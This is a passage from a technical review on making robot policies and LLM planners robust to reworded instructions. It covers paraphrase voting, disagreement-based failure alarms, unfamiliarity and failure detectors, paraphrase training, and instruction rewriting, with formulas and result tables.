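Li and colleagues tested whether voting across paraphrases could make up for a policy's poor handling of rewording. At each step, the policy proposes one movement per wording. The movements are lists of numbers that rarely match exactly, so the robot cannot count votes. Instead, it executes the medoid, the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others. If the proposals are 1, 2 and 9 centimetres, the medoid is 2, whereas the mean is 4, which the policy did not propose for any wording. Using the mean can also be dangerous, because averaging a grasp from the left with one from the right sends the gripper into the object.

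A formula shows what combining proposals can achieve. Write the proposal under wording k as

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + bₖ + εₖ,

where a* is a correct movement, bₖ is the systematic error that the wording causes, and εₖ is random noise with an average of zero. If the noise is independent, the expected squared error of the mean Ā of K proposals is

E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖².

The noise term shrinks as K grows, but the bias term shrinks only if the wordings bias the arm in different directions. Suppose each of three wordings moves the gripper 2 centimetres too far left on average, with a noise variance of 9. One proposal has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, and the mean of three has 4 + 3 = 7. Adding more wordings with the same bias can't bring the error below 4. The formula describes the mean, but the medoid is one of the same proposals, so it also has any error they all share.

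The experiment used base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, with the same 250 starting states for every method.

| What the robot executed at each step | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Movement from the training instruction | 85.6 |
| Medoid of four samples of the training instruction | 86.4 |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8 |
| Medoid of four samples of one paraphrase | 58.0 |
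| Movement from the most confident of three paraphrases | 57.6 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| Movement from one paraphrase | 47.6 |

The vote among three paraphrases is the realistic case, because a deployed robot receives the user's wording, not the training instruction. It succeeded 53.2% of the time, and its lead over a single paraphrase could be due to chance. Choosing the paraphrase with the most confident movement did slightly better, at 57.6%, but fell 28 points short of the training instruction. Adding the training instruction to the vote raised success to 68.8%, which is still worse than following that instruction alone. At 72% of the steps, the medoid came from one of the paraphrases.

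Repeated samples of one paraphrase show the two terms of the formula most clearly. The medoid of four samples scored 6.4 points higher than a single random sample, as expected from reducing noise. That gain is uncertain when the analysis allows for differences between tasks. The medoid still scored 27.6 points below the training instruction because all four samples shared the paraphrase's bias.

The stronger OpenVLA-OFT had less lost performance to recover. On LIBERO-Goal, one paraphrase lowered its success rate by 10.4 points, and a paraphrase-only vote regained 3.6 of them, though this gain may also be due to chance.

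These results are compatible with those on trivia. Assistant models have seen many ways of asking a question, so their errors can differ from one wording to the next. Base OpenVLA was fine-tuned on one wording per task, and all the paraphrases are poor substitutes for it. Cox and colleagues also used disagreement to identify doubtful answers, not to choose a better one. A robot could do the same and stop or ask for help when the proposals differ.

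### Disagreement as a failure alarm

Li and colleagues tested this idea on OpenVLA-OFT, in a version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug in the scene. The robot always followed the training instruction, while software recorded what it would have done under the paraphrases. The disagreement score was the average distance between all pairs of proposed movements. The robot failed in 51 of 500 episodes.

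Episode length can inflate the score of almost any alarm in such a test, because a successful episode ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one runs until time is up. On the standard scenes, the number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 100%. Paraphrase disagreement had an AUROC of 83.6% over whole episodes, but 48.0% over the first five steps, which every episode reached. The standard scenes had only 14 failures, so the 48.0% figure is too uncertain to show that the signal is useless.

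The scenes with the extra mug had enough failures for a fairer comparison. The table covers the first five planning steps. The last column gives the share of successful episodes that would set off a false alarm with the threshold set to catch 80% of failures.

| Signal | AUROC, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between paraphrases | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| Disagreement between altered camera images | 51.2 | 64.1 |
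| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 50.9 | 77.3 |
| Change between successive planned movements | 52.4 | 84.2 |

Paraphrase disagreement was the only signal distinguishable from chance at this stage, and it was available from the first step. But it would work poorly as a warning in practice, because catching about 41 of the 51 failures would also mean interrupting roughly 300 of the 449 successful episodes. Later in the episode, it was no longer ahead. By about the twelfth step, the noise method and the comparison of successive movements reached 70% to 79%, although those figures come from the slower episodes that were still running.

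Altered camera images produced about four times as much disagreement as paraphrases did, but the early AUROC of that disagreement was close to chance, so the amount of disagreement did not indicate how useful it was.

Thresholds also transferred badly between groups of tasks. Li and colleagues set a threshold so that 10% of steps in LIBERO-Object would exceed it, but 39% of steps exceeded it in LIBERO-Spatial. The system would have called for help in half of all episodes.

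The experiment also doesn't show whether disagreement predicts failures caused by the user's own wording, which is the case that matters most here. The robot never acted on a paraphrase, and the added difficulty came from a mug.

### When agreement is evidence of a correct answer

Agreement measures how concentrated the answers are, but they can agree on a wrong one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state a condition under which agreement guarantees correctness. They studied chart-reading models by drawing the same data in eight styles, which kept the right answer the same.

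If no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have more than a 1/L share of all answers. So if the most common answer has a share above 1/L, it must be right. When errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, this threshold is one third. When they all fall on the same wrong answer, L is 1, and even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

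A choice between two bowls always has L = 1, because the metal bowl is the only possible mistake. KnowNo's five options let errors spread more widely, but a kitchen scene will often contain one especially tempting wrong choice. On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. These medians correspond to thresholds of 67% to 75%, but they are not guarantees, since errors were even more concentrated on about half of those charts.

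Small samples also exaggerate agreement. With three wordings and two bowls, at least two answers must match, so agreement can't fall below 67%. A planner that chose by tossing a coin would average 75%. The share of answer pairs that match, which Khanbayov and Kurban offer as an unbiased alternative, would average 50%.

Varying the input is still better than repeating it. A majority vote over answers to the same chart drawn in eight styles was 4.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than a vote over eight answers to one image, and agreement across styles was also better at identifying errors. But high agreement is a poor goal in itself. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers, agreement on new types of chart rose in all five runs while majority-vote accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points.

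Some mistakes recur each time a model is asked the same question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model made nine errors on factual questions and repeated four of them in all three further samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that some confident errors on hard science questions also recur under different prompts. Part of the agreement in that study came from the position of the answer options. When the options were reordered, GPT-4.1's majority choice kept the same content in only 56% of cases.

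Planners that choose a lettered option can favour particular letters, as GPT-3.5 favoured D and E in KnowNo. If every paraphrase comes with the same list in the same order, this preference will look like agreement about the task. Shuffling the options separately for each paraphrase would help expose it. Rewording can't expose a missing object or a swapped label in the scene description, because all the paraphrases share that description. Agreement is most informative when the likely mistakes depend on the wording, such as confusion over an unusual name for a bowl, and when different wordings would lead to different mistakes.

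### Computing cost and lost reasons

Running a policy that moves an arm on several versions of an instruction slows every planning step. OpenVLA-OFT took 101 milliseconds with one instruction, 301 with four and 583 with eight, even though the software processed the camera images only once. An LLM planner may need the extra answers only once per request, and software can generate them in parallel. But 12 answers per step add up in a long plan, and Xin and colleagues face a similar overhead when they average over paraphrases for a conformal threshold.

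A single answer may sometimes be enough to identify requests that need closer checking. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), the entropy of one answer predicted whether a medical image model would change that answer when the prompt was reworded, with an AUROC of 82%. Software could sample paraphrases only when entropy is high, though nobody has shown that this works for robot instructions.

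Paraphrasing can introduce errors. Wording (d) is "Put the bowl in the microwave. The metal one threw sparks last time." A program that paraphrases it concisely might produce "Please microwave the bowl", losing the reason that made the request clear. If only some paraphrases lose it, the planner's answers will diverge, and the variance split will attribute the disagreement to the wording, even though the planner may have interpreted the original request correctly. If all of them lose it, the robot may ask which bowl the person wants, or consistently choose the metal one.

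A paraphraser can also add detail, turning "the bowl" into "the plastic bowl" and hiding a real ambiguity. Strict filtering doesn't seem to prevent such changes reliably, since one researcher rejected a third of Li and colleagues' paraphrases. SPUQ offers some protection because it compares against the answer to the original wording, so the calculation always includes the user's own sentence, with its mention of the sparks.

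## Detecting unfamiliar instructions from a model's internal features

A feature-based detector needs only one run of the model per request, whereas paraphrase sampling needs several. As a neural network processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal features. Software can measure how far these are from the features of known tasks, and a large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. When a request is reworded, it is hard to tell whether the distance comes from an unfamiliar task or unfamiliar wording.

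### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity with two small networks that receive the same input. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is meaningless but always the same for the same input. Developers train the other network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on known cases. With f for the target and g for the predictor, the unfamiliarity of an input x is the distance between their outputs:

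r(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖.

The two outputs are close on inputs like those in training, but nothing in training made them agree on other inputs, so r is usually larger there.

Suppose the target computes x², the predictor can only be a straight line, and all known cases lie between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, which is off by at most 0.17 in that range. At x = 3, the target gives 9 and the line gives 2.83, an error of 6.17.

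RND comes from reinforcement learning, where it encourages a program to explore situations it has rarely visited. A false alarm there leads to a little wasted exploration, but it can make a household robot ask a needless question.

### How CURE scores a plan

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply RND to LLM planners in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*. Their method, CURE, works as follows:

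1. The planner receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes a plan.
2. Software feeds the instruction, scene and plan to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. It keeps the final-layer hidden state of the last token, which represents the whole case.
3. An RND predictor, trained on known tasks, processes this hidden state. Its error is the unfamiliarity score r.
4. A second small network, trained on labelled examples, takes the same hidden state and estimates the instruction's ambiguity a, between 0 and 1, and the plan's chance of success p.
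5. A formula combines the three numbers into one uncertainty score.

The formula is

U = 1 − α₁ × (1 − α₂ × a) × p + α₃ × r,

with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.6 and α₃ = 30.

A clear instruction with the invented values a = 0, p = 0.9 and r = 0.002 has uncertainty U = 1 − 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.16. If the instruction were fully ambiguous, U would rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.70. U would also be 0.70 if the instruction stayed clear but r increased to 0.02. U alone cannot distinguish these two cases, although the separate terms could.

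U is also not a probability, since a large r can push it above 1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that U would need a further calibration step to match actual success rates.

### How much the unfamiliarity score adds

The experiments used KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. KnowNo outputs a set of options instead of a score, so the team used the probability of its top option as its confidence. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's confidence and the robot's success. A correlation of 1 means the two match perfectly in order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

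Their other measure starts with a curve. Suppose a person helps with the most uncertain tasks first, and every task with help succeeds. Plotting the overall success rate against the share of tasks that receive help gives a curve, and the area under it is the average success rate over all help rates. That area depends heavily on how good the planner is, so the team rescales it:

normalised area = (actual area − random area) / (perfect area − random area).

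If the planner alone succeeds at rate y, asking for help on randomly chosen tasks raises the success rate in a straight line from y to 1, and the area under that line is (1 + y)/2. With a perfect estimator, the planner asks for help on exactly the tasks it would otherwise fail, which gives an area of 1 − (1 − y)²/2. The difference is y(1 − y)/2. The normalised area is 0 for an estimator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

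| Method | Kitchen, correlation | Kitchen, area | Tabletop, correlation | Tabletop, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo's top probability | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |

CURE ranked tasks clearly better than KnowNo's top probability did, but its estimate of unfamiliarity contributed little to the improvement. Adding that estimate raised the correlation from 0.417 to 0.454 in the kitchen and from 0.610 to 0.635 on the tabletop. The network trained to estimate ambiguity and success accounted for the rest of CURE's advantage over KnowNo, which was 69% in the kitchen and 92% on the tabletop. Much of the advantage may therefore reflect extra training, since that network learned from labelled tasks whereas KnowNo's probability came straight from the language model.

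The gain in success rate is smaller still. If the kitchen planner succeeded on 70% of tasks by itself, the areas in the table would correspond to average success rates of 89.1% for KnowNo, 90.1% for CURE without unfamiliarity and 90.6% for the full method.

The reported p-values imply about 300 tasks per experiment, which gives the kitchen correlation of 0.454 a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.54. Comparing two methods on the same tasks is more precise than this interval suggests, but the paper does not test the difference. The team tuned the weights in the kitchen setting, which may inflate the kitchen result. The tabletop gain is better evidence that the unfamiliarity score helps at all, because it was obtained with the same weights.

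Another problem is that the area measure gives credit as if asking for help always worked. A detector would get full credit for flagging "the plastic dish", even though asking the user about it is wasted effort.

### What rewording would do to the score

The hidden state in CURE mixes the wording with the task, the scene and the plan, so a remark about gardening could raise r even though the task is routine. Because r has a weight of 30, an increase of 0.01 adds 0.3 to the uncertainty. On a clear instruction, a fall in the expected success rate from 90% to 60% would add the same amount.

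The opposite error is more dangerous. "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" differs by one word from a request the robot may have carried out many times in the same scene. If the new instruction's hidden state is close to that of the familiar request, r will be low, and only the estimate of success could flag the problem.

Using the last token may offer some protection. If the plan comes last in the input, two wordings that lead to the same plan might produce similar hidden states, while a dangerous edit that changes the plan might produce a noticeably different one. This is speculation, because the reported experiments never vary the wording while holding the task fixed. Yin and colleagues report that CURE gives high uncertainty in unseen environments and needs new training there. They regard this as safe, which is reasonable if the concern is accidents, but a robot that asks about everything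 new would not be very useful in a new home.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four VLA policies on one-word edits to LIBERO-Object instructions, replacing the target object's name with that of another object the robot could see and reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On physical robots, two of the policies did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

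A simple classifier could still recover the newly requested object from the policies' internal features with high accuracy, but after fine-tuning the features were grouped mainly by scene. A detector based on overall distance between features would therefore probably treat the edited instruction as ordinary if the scene was familiar. Jiang and colleagues did not run such a detector, but they measured how much each instruction change altered the policies' intermediate action predictions. Random sentences generally altered them more than a switch to another visible object did, although only the switch gave the robot a different task it could carry out.

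### Failure detectors for VLA policies

A detector can predict failure instead of measuring unfamiliarity. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, argue that a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks and should not treat each one as a failure. They train a small network on a policy's final-layer features from both successful and failed attempts. The network outputs a failure score at each step, and a conformal threshold that varies over time limits false alarms on successful attempts.

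On simulated tasks not used in detector training, SAFE separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 78.0%, compared with 66.0% for an RND detector. With OpenVLA, SAFE scored 73.5% and RND scored 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. But the new tasks changed the instructions, objects and goals at once, so the comparison doesn't show how either detector handles a paraphrase.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed attempts. One part of their detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

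d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the current feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the fine-tuning data. This measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. Replacing it with RND brought no improvement on average. The other part checks whether successive movement plans agree. The whole detector adds only about 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77, far less than sampling several paraphrases would. However, Seligmann and colleagues warn that it can miss a policy that moves smoothly while ignoring its instruction, which is how the policies behaved when Jiang and colleagues changed the target.

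Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) treat unfamiliarity and failure separately in *VLA-Scope*. They ran OpenVLA on 1,400 altered versions of LIBERO-Spatial tasks, including 200 with changed instructions. A classifier that used only image features flagged 18 of those 200 as unfamiliar, and adding text features raised this to 170. The classifier was trained on similarly altered instructions for other tasks, so it may have learned to recognise the benchmark's style of rewriting and could do worse on a person's conversational instructions.

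OpenVLA succeeded on many of the inputs that the detector flagged. Across all seven kinds of change, it succeeded in 751 attempts and failed in 649. No kind of change had a failure rate above 77.5%, so at least 45 of the 200 attempts with changed instructions succeeded. The detector flagged all but 30 of these 200, so at least 15 of the flagged attempts succeeded.

A second model then predicts failure from the type of change, the robot's movements so far and its accumulated features. Its AUROC rose from 68.5% after 10 actions to 85.0% after 60. The better version of SAFE, retrained on the same attempts, scored 80.6%. These figures pool all seven kinds of change.

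### SAFE under a mixture of shifts

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of SAFE under rewording in *SAFECAST*. They trained and calibrated SAFE on ordinary attempts, then tested it under shifted conditions. Their own version, SAFECAST, adds attempts with paraphrased instructions or altered scenes to both training and calibration. The table includes F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

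| Policy and setting | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The area here covers only the part of the ROC curve that the tested thresholds reach, so a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean the detector is worse than guessing. The F1 scores are more worrying because SAFE scored lower on both real-robot tests than a rule that always predicts failure, and SAFECAST did too on the π0 test. Such a rule would be useless in practice, so the calibrated alarms achieved little in these tests.

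Adding altered examples improved both measures in every row, though the gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is unclear how much the paraphrases contributed. In a separate comparison for OpenVLA, visual changes alone and language changes alone each gave an area of 0.48, and combining them gave 0.56. For π0, the combination did worst, at 0.28 compared with 0.47 and 0.44 for the single types of change. The test attempts also mixed visual and language shifts, so none of the scores measures performance under rewording alone.

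Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried instructions that reversed the goal, such as placing the bowl "anywhere except on the plate". π0's success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%. Adding such examples to the detector's training data generally did not improve failure detection.

### A matched test

An experiment could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording by varying them independently. Researchers would choose some tasks from the detector's training set and some new ones, and write a terse and a conversational request for each. Several people who had seen the scene would confirm that both requests in a pair mean the same thing. The scene and starting position would stay the same within each pair.

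The researchers would then set the alarm threshold so that 10% of terse requests for known tasks exceed it, and leave it there. The results might look like this, with invented alarm rates:

| | Terse request | Conversational request |
|---|---|---|
| Known task | 10% | 60% |
| New task | 55% | 90% |

This detector reacts slightly more to conversational wording than to a new task. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the robot still succeeds. If it succeeds on 95% of known tasks under both wordings, nearly all the extra alarms are false. If its success rate falls to 45% with conversational requests, many of those alarms are justified, and the remedy is to simplify the request. The test therefore has to record success as well as alarms, and report how well the detector's score predicts failure within each of the four groups.

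For CURE, the researchers should score each wording of a request twice, once with the plan the planner wrote for that wording and once with a single plan used for both wordings. Any difference in scores that remains when the plan is the same must come from the wording itself. A difference that appears only with the planner's own plans would show that the wording changed the score by changing the plan.

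The test also needs short edits that matter, such as replacing "plastic" with "metal" or "bowl" with "dish". The first changes the goal, while the second keeps the goal but may cause the policy to fail. A detector that flags neither misses the cases where a warning would be most useful.

Distinguishing a 10% alarm rate from a 20% one would take up to about 200 requests per group, by the same calculation as for the planner tests with added reasons. People who haven't seen the terse versions should write the conversational requests, and the detector's training data should contain none of their phrasings.

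## Training on varied phrasings and rewriting instructions before execution

Developers can change a policy to make it less sensitive to wording, usually by training it on more phrasings. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and have a program rewrite each request into words the policy handles well. Rewriting doesn't require access to the policy's weights, as training does, but it can lose information from the request.

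### The same demonstrations with 210 phrasings

Li and colleagues trained base OpenVLA for 2,000 more steps on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations. They kept the images and movements the same but used software to replace every instruction with one of 210 paraphrases, 21 for each of the ten tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and the training took about an hour. They also trained a control policy for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations with the original instructions, to separate the effect of the new wordings from that of extra training. The table gives success rates in percent, over 250 matched episodes per cell.

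| Policy | Canonical instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld polite phrasings | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Control, original wording | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not tested |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

Paraphrasing lowered the untouched policy's score by 38.0 points and the control's by 32.0. The policy trained on paraphrases scored 2.0 points higher with them than with the canonical wording, a difference within the noise. When the team repeated both kinds of training with another random seed, paraphrasing lowered the score of the policy trained on paraphrases by 2.0 points and the control's by 36.8.

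The paraphrase-trained policy could have memorised 210 strings instead of ten, but its results on the withheld phrasings are evidence against that. Those phrasings used polite frames and filler openers that were absent from every policy's training. They lowered the control's score by 26.4 points and had no measurable effect on the paraphrase-trained policy. Typing errors, also absent from its training, still lowered its score by 6.8 points, though that could be chance given the number of comparisons.

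The paraphrase-trained policy still relied on its instructions, which matters because a policy could also perform steadily across phrasings by ignoring them. When given another task's instruction, it completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, so its instruction reliance was 97%. On LIBERO-Goal, the same training cut the performance drop caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 to 4.0 points, and the policy never completed the original task when given a wrong instruction.

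That check uses instructions for entirely different tasks, so it doesn't test whether the policy has begun to overlook small details that matter. This is a concern because one researcher rejected a third of the test paraphrases, and if the training pool resembles them, some demonstrations are now paired with instructions that don't quite match. On the Spatial paraphrases judged to change the task, the trained policy lost only 1.9 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the policy overlooked real changes or the labels were too strict.

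Success on canonical instructions fell slightly, by 4.0 points in the first run and 2.4 in the second. It also fell in the controls, by 2.8 and 5.6 points, so the extra training is a more likely cause than the paraphrases. Before this training, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal was 10.4 points lower with paraphrases than with canonical instructions. The training eliminated this gap, raising success with paraphrases from 89.6% to 96.8% but lowering canonical success by 3.2 points.

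### Where training on paraphrases helps less

Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) found a smaller benefit in an independent experiment, reported in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*. They trained policies to follow machine-written Greek instructions for ten simulated tasks, then tested them on Greek from a different translator. Three policies trained on one phrasing per task lost 30.8, 24.8 and 14.4 points (23.3 on average), while three trained on seven phrasings lost 12.4, 11.2 and 13.4 (12.3 on average). However, training on seven phrasings lowered performance on English instructions by 3.6 points. All six policies still did better with the new translator's instructions than with wrong ones.

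The second translator changed a content word in five of the ten instructions, whereas Li and colleagues' paraphrases kept the names of the objects. That may be why the Greek penalty only halved. Because the paraphrases kept those names, Li and colleagues' result also doesn't show that training on paraphrases would fix a failure on "hot plate". Fixing that failure would require training on phrasings that vary the nouns.

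The number of phrasings probably matters too. *In-Context VLA* (2026) varied the number of templates used to word the spatial information in a policy's prompt. Success on the original instructions was near its maximum with very few templates, but success on paraphrases kept improving up to about 24, so testing only the original wording would have greatly underestimated how many templates were useful.

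The π0 version that Watts and Cui studied had already been trained on rephrased instructions, which they estimate improved its success on natural requests by a relative 20%. Even so, single-word edits changed its success by up to 61 points. New tasks are harder still, because paraphrases can teach a policy that several sentences mean the same known task but teach it little about an object whose name never appears in the training data.

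### Is the architecture at fault?

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that training on more phrasings is inefficient, because the policies already retain the task internally but fail to turn it into movement. Its main evidence comes from an experiment on VLA-Adapter, a small policy with a separate module for movements. While the policy followed a paraphrased instruction, the researchers replaced the language model's output, just before the movement module's last block, with its output for the canonical instruction. This raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

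One remedy passes the instruction through T5, a text encoder that receives no images and whose weights stay fixed, and then trains the movement module from scratch using only canonical instructions. On LIBERO-Para, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA, but only from 73.6% to 75.6% for π0.5. In a small real-robot test with six tasks in one scene, the original VLA-Adapter never succeeded, while the modified version succeeded in 50% of trials with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

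These gains are good evidence that the route from text to movement matters, but weaker evidence that the architecture is the root cause. The swap gives the movement module an input familiar from training, so it would also help if the only fault were training on just ten instructions. Li and colleagues removed nearly all of OpenVLA's performance loss, on milder paraphrases, without changing its architecture. The altered VLA-Adapter still scores 27 points lower on LIBERO-Para than on canonical instructions.

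The same researchers built ParaVLA, a small policy that processes text and images separately until the final module. It scored 92% with canonical instructions and 91% with one handwritten paraphrase per task, which they call near-perfect robustness. That description holds only for this easier test, since ParaVLA scored 72.5% on the full LIBERO-Para set. Using a larger vision model did not improve it as expected.

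### Richer descriptions of each demonstration

Training text can vary in what it describes as well as in its wording. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Kim, Trevithick and colleagues labelled each stretch of a demonstration in four formats: the arm's movements, the object's destination, a terse command and natural speech. They also added labels at three levels, from the whole task down to single movements such as a grasp.

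They tested the policies with planners built on three language models, then had one of those models rephrase every planner's instructions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, over 240 simulated kitchen episodes per condition.

| Training text | Opus 5 as planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description per subtask | −1.3 | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| Four formats | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
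| Four formats at three levels | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 |

With four formats, no change exceeded 0.9 percentage points. But most of the improvement over a single description comes from one planner, where the loss shrank from ten episodes to two, and there was only one training run. The gain in overall success is more convincing. Across the six conditions, the policy with all the labels succeeded in 45% to 49% of episodes, compared with 33% to 39% for the policy with one description per subtask.

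### Editing the weights directly

Two recent methods build the rewording of instructions into the policy itself, without further training. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit π0.5's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network. In the best of three attempts, it changed the embeddings of 65 words, such as "cooker", moving them towards those of familiar words, such as "stove". The success rate on 765 reworded instructions not used in the editing rose from 86.3% to 92.0%, as 48 failures became successes and four successes became failures. The edits did not affect instructions that contained none of the edited words.

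Such an edit works like a permanent substitution that ignores context. If "dish" becomes nearly the same as "plate", the policy may do better on "put the cup on the dish" but worse when a dish and a plate are both on the table.

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, repaired a misreading of sentence structure instead. When π0.5 received the instruction to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", it dropped the cube on the way. It did much better with a sentence that named the bowl after each object. For each edited layer, let the rows of K be its inputs under the original instruction, and the rows of V the changes in its output that the clearer sentence would produce. The edit to the weights is

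ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V,

which is approximately the smallest change that gives the original sentence the effect of the clearer one. The constant λ keeps the edit from becoming too large. With the instruction unchanged, success rose from 27 to 106 of 128 episodes.

In the 64 episodes that tested both methods, sending the clearer sentence to the unedited policy succeeded 57 times and editing the policy succeeded 50 times. The difference could be due to chance, but rewriting the request is simpler when a working sentence is already available.

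### Rewriting by rule

Watts and Cui's method learns in advance which wordings a policy handles well:

1. A vision-language model proposes many phrasings of a set of practice tasks.
2. Software scores each phrasing. For eight tasks the score is the success rate over 36 simulated attempts. For tasks without a simulator, it is the error in the predicted gripper command compared with a recorded demonstration.
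3. A language model condenses the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish", or changing "onto" to "on".
4. When a request arrives, one model writes notes on it and the camera image. A second applies the rules and rewrites the request once, before the robot moves.

The policy doesn't change. The two model calls take about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on which model applies the rules, and the robot then runs at its normal speed.

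Rewriting instructions improved π0's success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms on 12 tasks that had not been used to develop the rules. The absolute gains were modest because π0's initial success rate was low. When Claude applied the rules, success on requests written by people rose from 23.0% to about 28.0%, a gain of 5 points, or 21.7% in relative terms.

Part of that gain comes from rephrasing alone. Watts and Cui also tested a rewriter with a single generic rule. Compared with that rewriter, the learned rules improved success by 26.6% on deliberately convoluted requests, 11.2% on human-written requests and 4.7% on natural machine-written requests, though the last figure could be due to chance. For human-written requests, this implies that about 2 points of the 5-point gain came from generic rewriting and 3 from the learned rules.

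On familiar LIBERO tasks, similar rules raised π0.5's success from 93.6% to 97.8%. Most of the improvement came from a few changes, such as replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on the roughly nine test phrases that contained such words. On unfamiliar tasks, the rules made no difference. No fixed rule about colour could work for both of the eggplant tasks described earlier.

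Rewriting can damage a good instruction. On the 12 π0 tasks, the generic rewriter lowered success with canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, though with only one such instruction per task the figure is uncertain. Let w be the chance that a rewrite changes the goal, f₀ the chance of failure with the original wording, and f₁ the chance with a faithful rewrite. If a changed goal always counts as a failure, rewriting improves success when

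(1 − w) × (1 − f₁) > 1 − f₀.

For "switch on the hot plate", f₀ is 98%, so even an error-prone rewriter would help. For a canonical instruction, f₁ can hardly be lower than f₀, so any risk of changing the goal makes rewriting do more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to leave an instruction unchanged when it already matches wording that works.

### Choosing the nearest training instruction

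A simpler program could replace the request with the most similar instruction from the policy's training data. Li and colleagues tested how often this picks the right instruction out of ten when similarity is measured by shared three-letter sequences. It did so for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases, but for only 75.7% of the structural rewrites on LIBERO-Spatial. Comparing sentence embeddings instead gave 62.9% on those rewrites. The Spatial instructions differ only in the phrase that locates the bowl, so the rest of each sentence doesn't help tell them apart.

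The team did not run the robot with the retrieved instructions, but its other results allow a rough estimate. If base OpenVLA succeeds 85.6% of the time after a correct match and 2.4% after a wrong one, its success on structural rewrites would be

0.757 × 85.6% + 0.243 × 2.4% = 65.4%.

That is well above the 37.6% it achieved with the rewrites themselves and well below the 79.2% it achieved after training on paraphrases.

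These failures are also worse than the average suggests. A wrong match gives the policy a familiar instruction for the wrong task, so a detector wouldn't catch the error from the wording. A program that always picks from a fixed list will also pick something when the person wants a task that isn't on it, a limit that rules that only change phrasing don't have.

### How a rewrite can lose the right bowl

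Wording (d) is "Put the bowl in the microwave. The metal one threw sparks last time." If the training data contains one instruction for the plastic bowl and one for the metal bowl, matching by letter sequences would choose the metal bowl, because the request contains "metal" but not "plastic".

Like a paraphraser, a free-form rewriter can mistakenly drop the remark about the sparks or name the plastic bowl when the person said only "the bowl". The table uses invented values for the chance that the most plausible reading is wrong.

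| Request | Rewrite | Doubt, judged from the request | Doubt, judged from the rewrite | Result if the robot judges from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (d), with the sparks | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 1% | 20% | needless question |
| (d), with the sparks | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 1% | 0% | acts correctly |
| Bare command | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 20% | 0% | acts, wrong one time in five |
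| (c), sore back | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0% | 0% | acts correctly |

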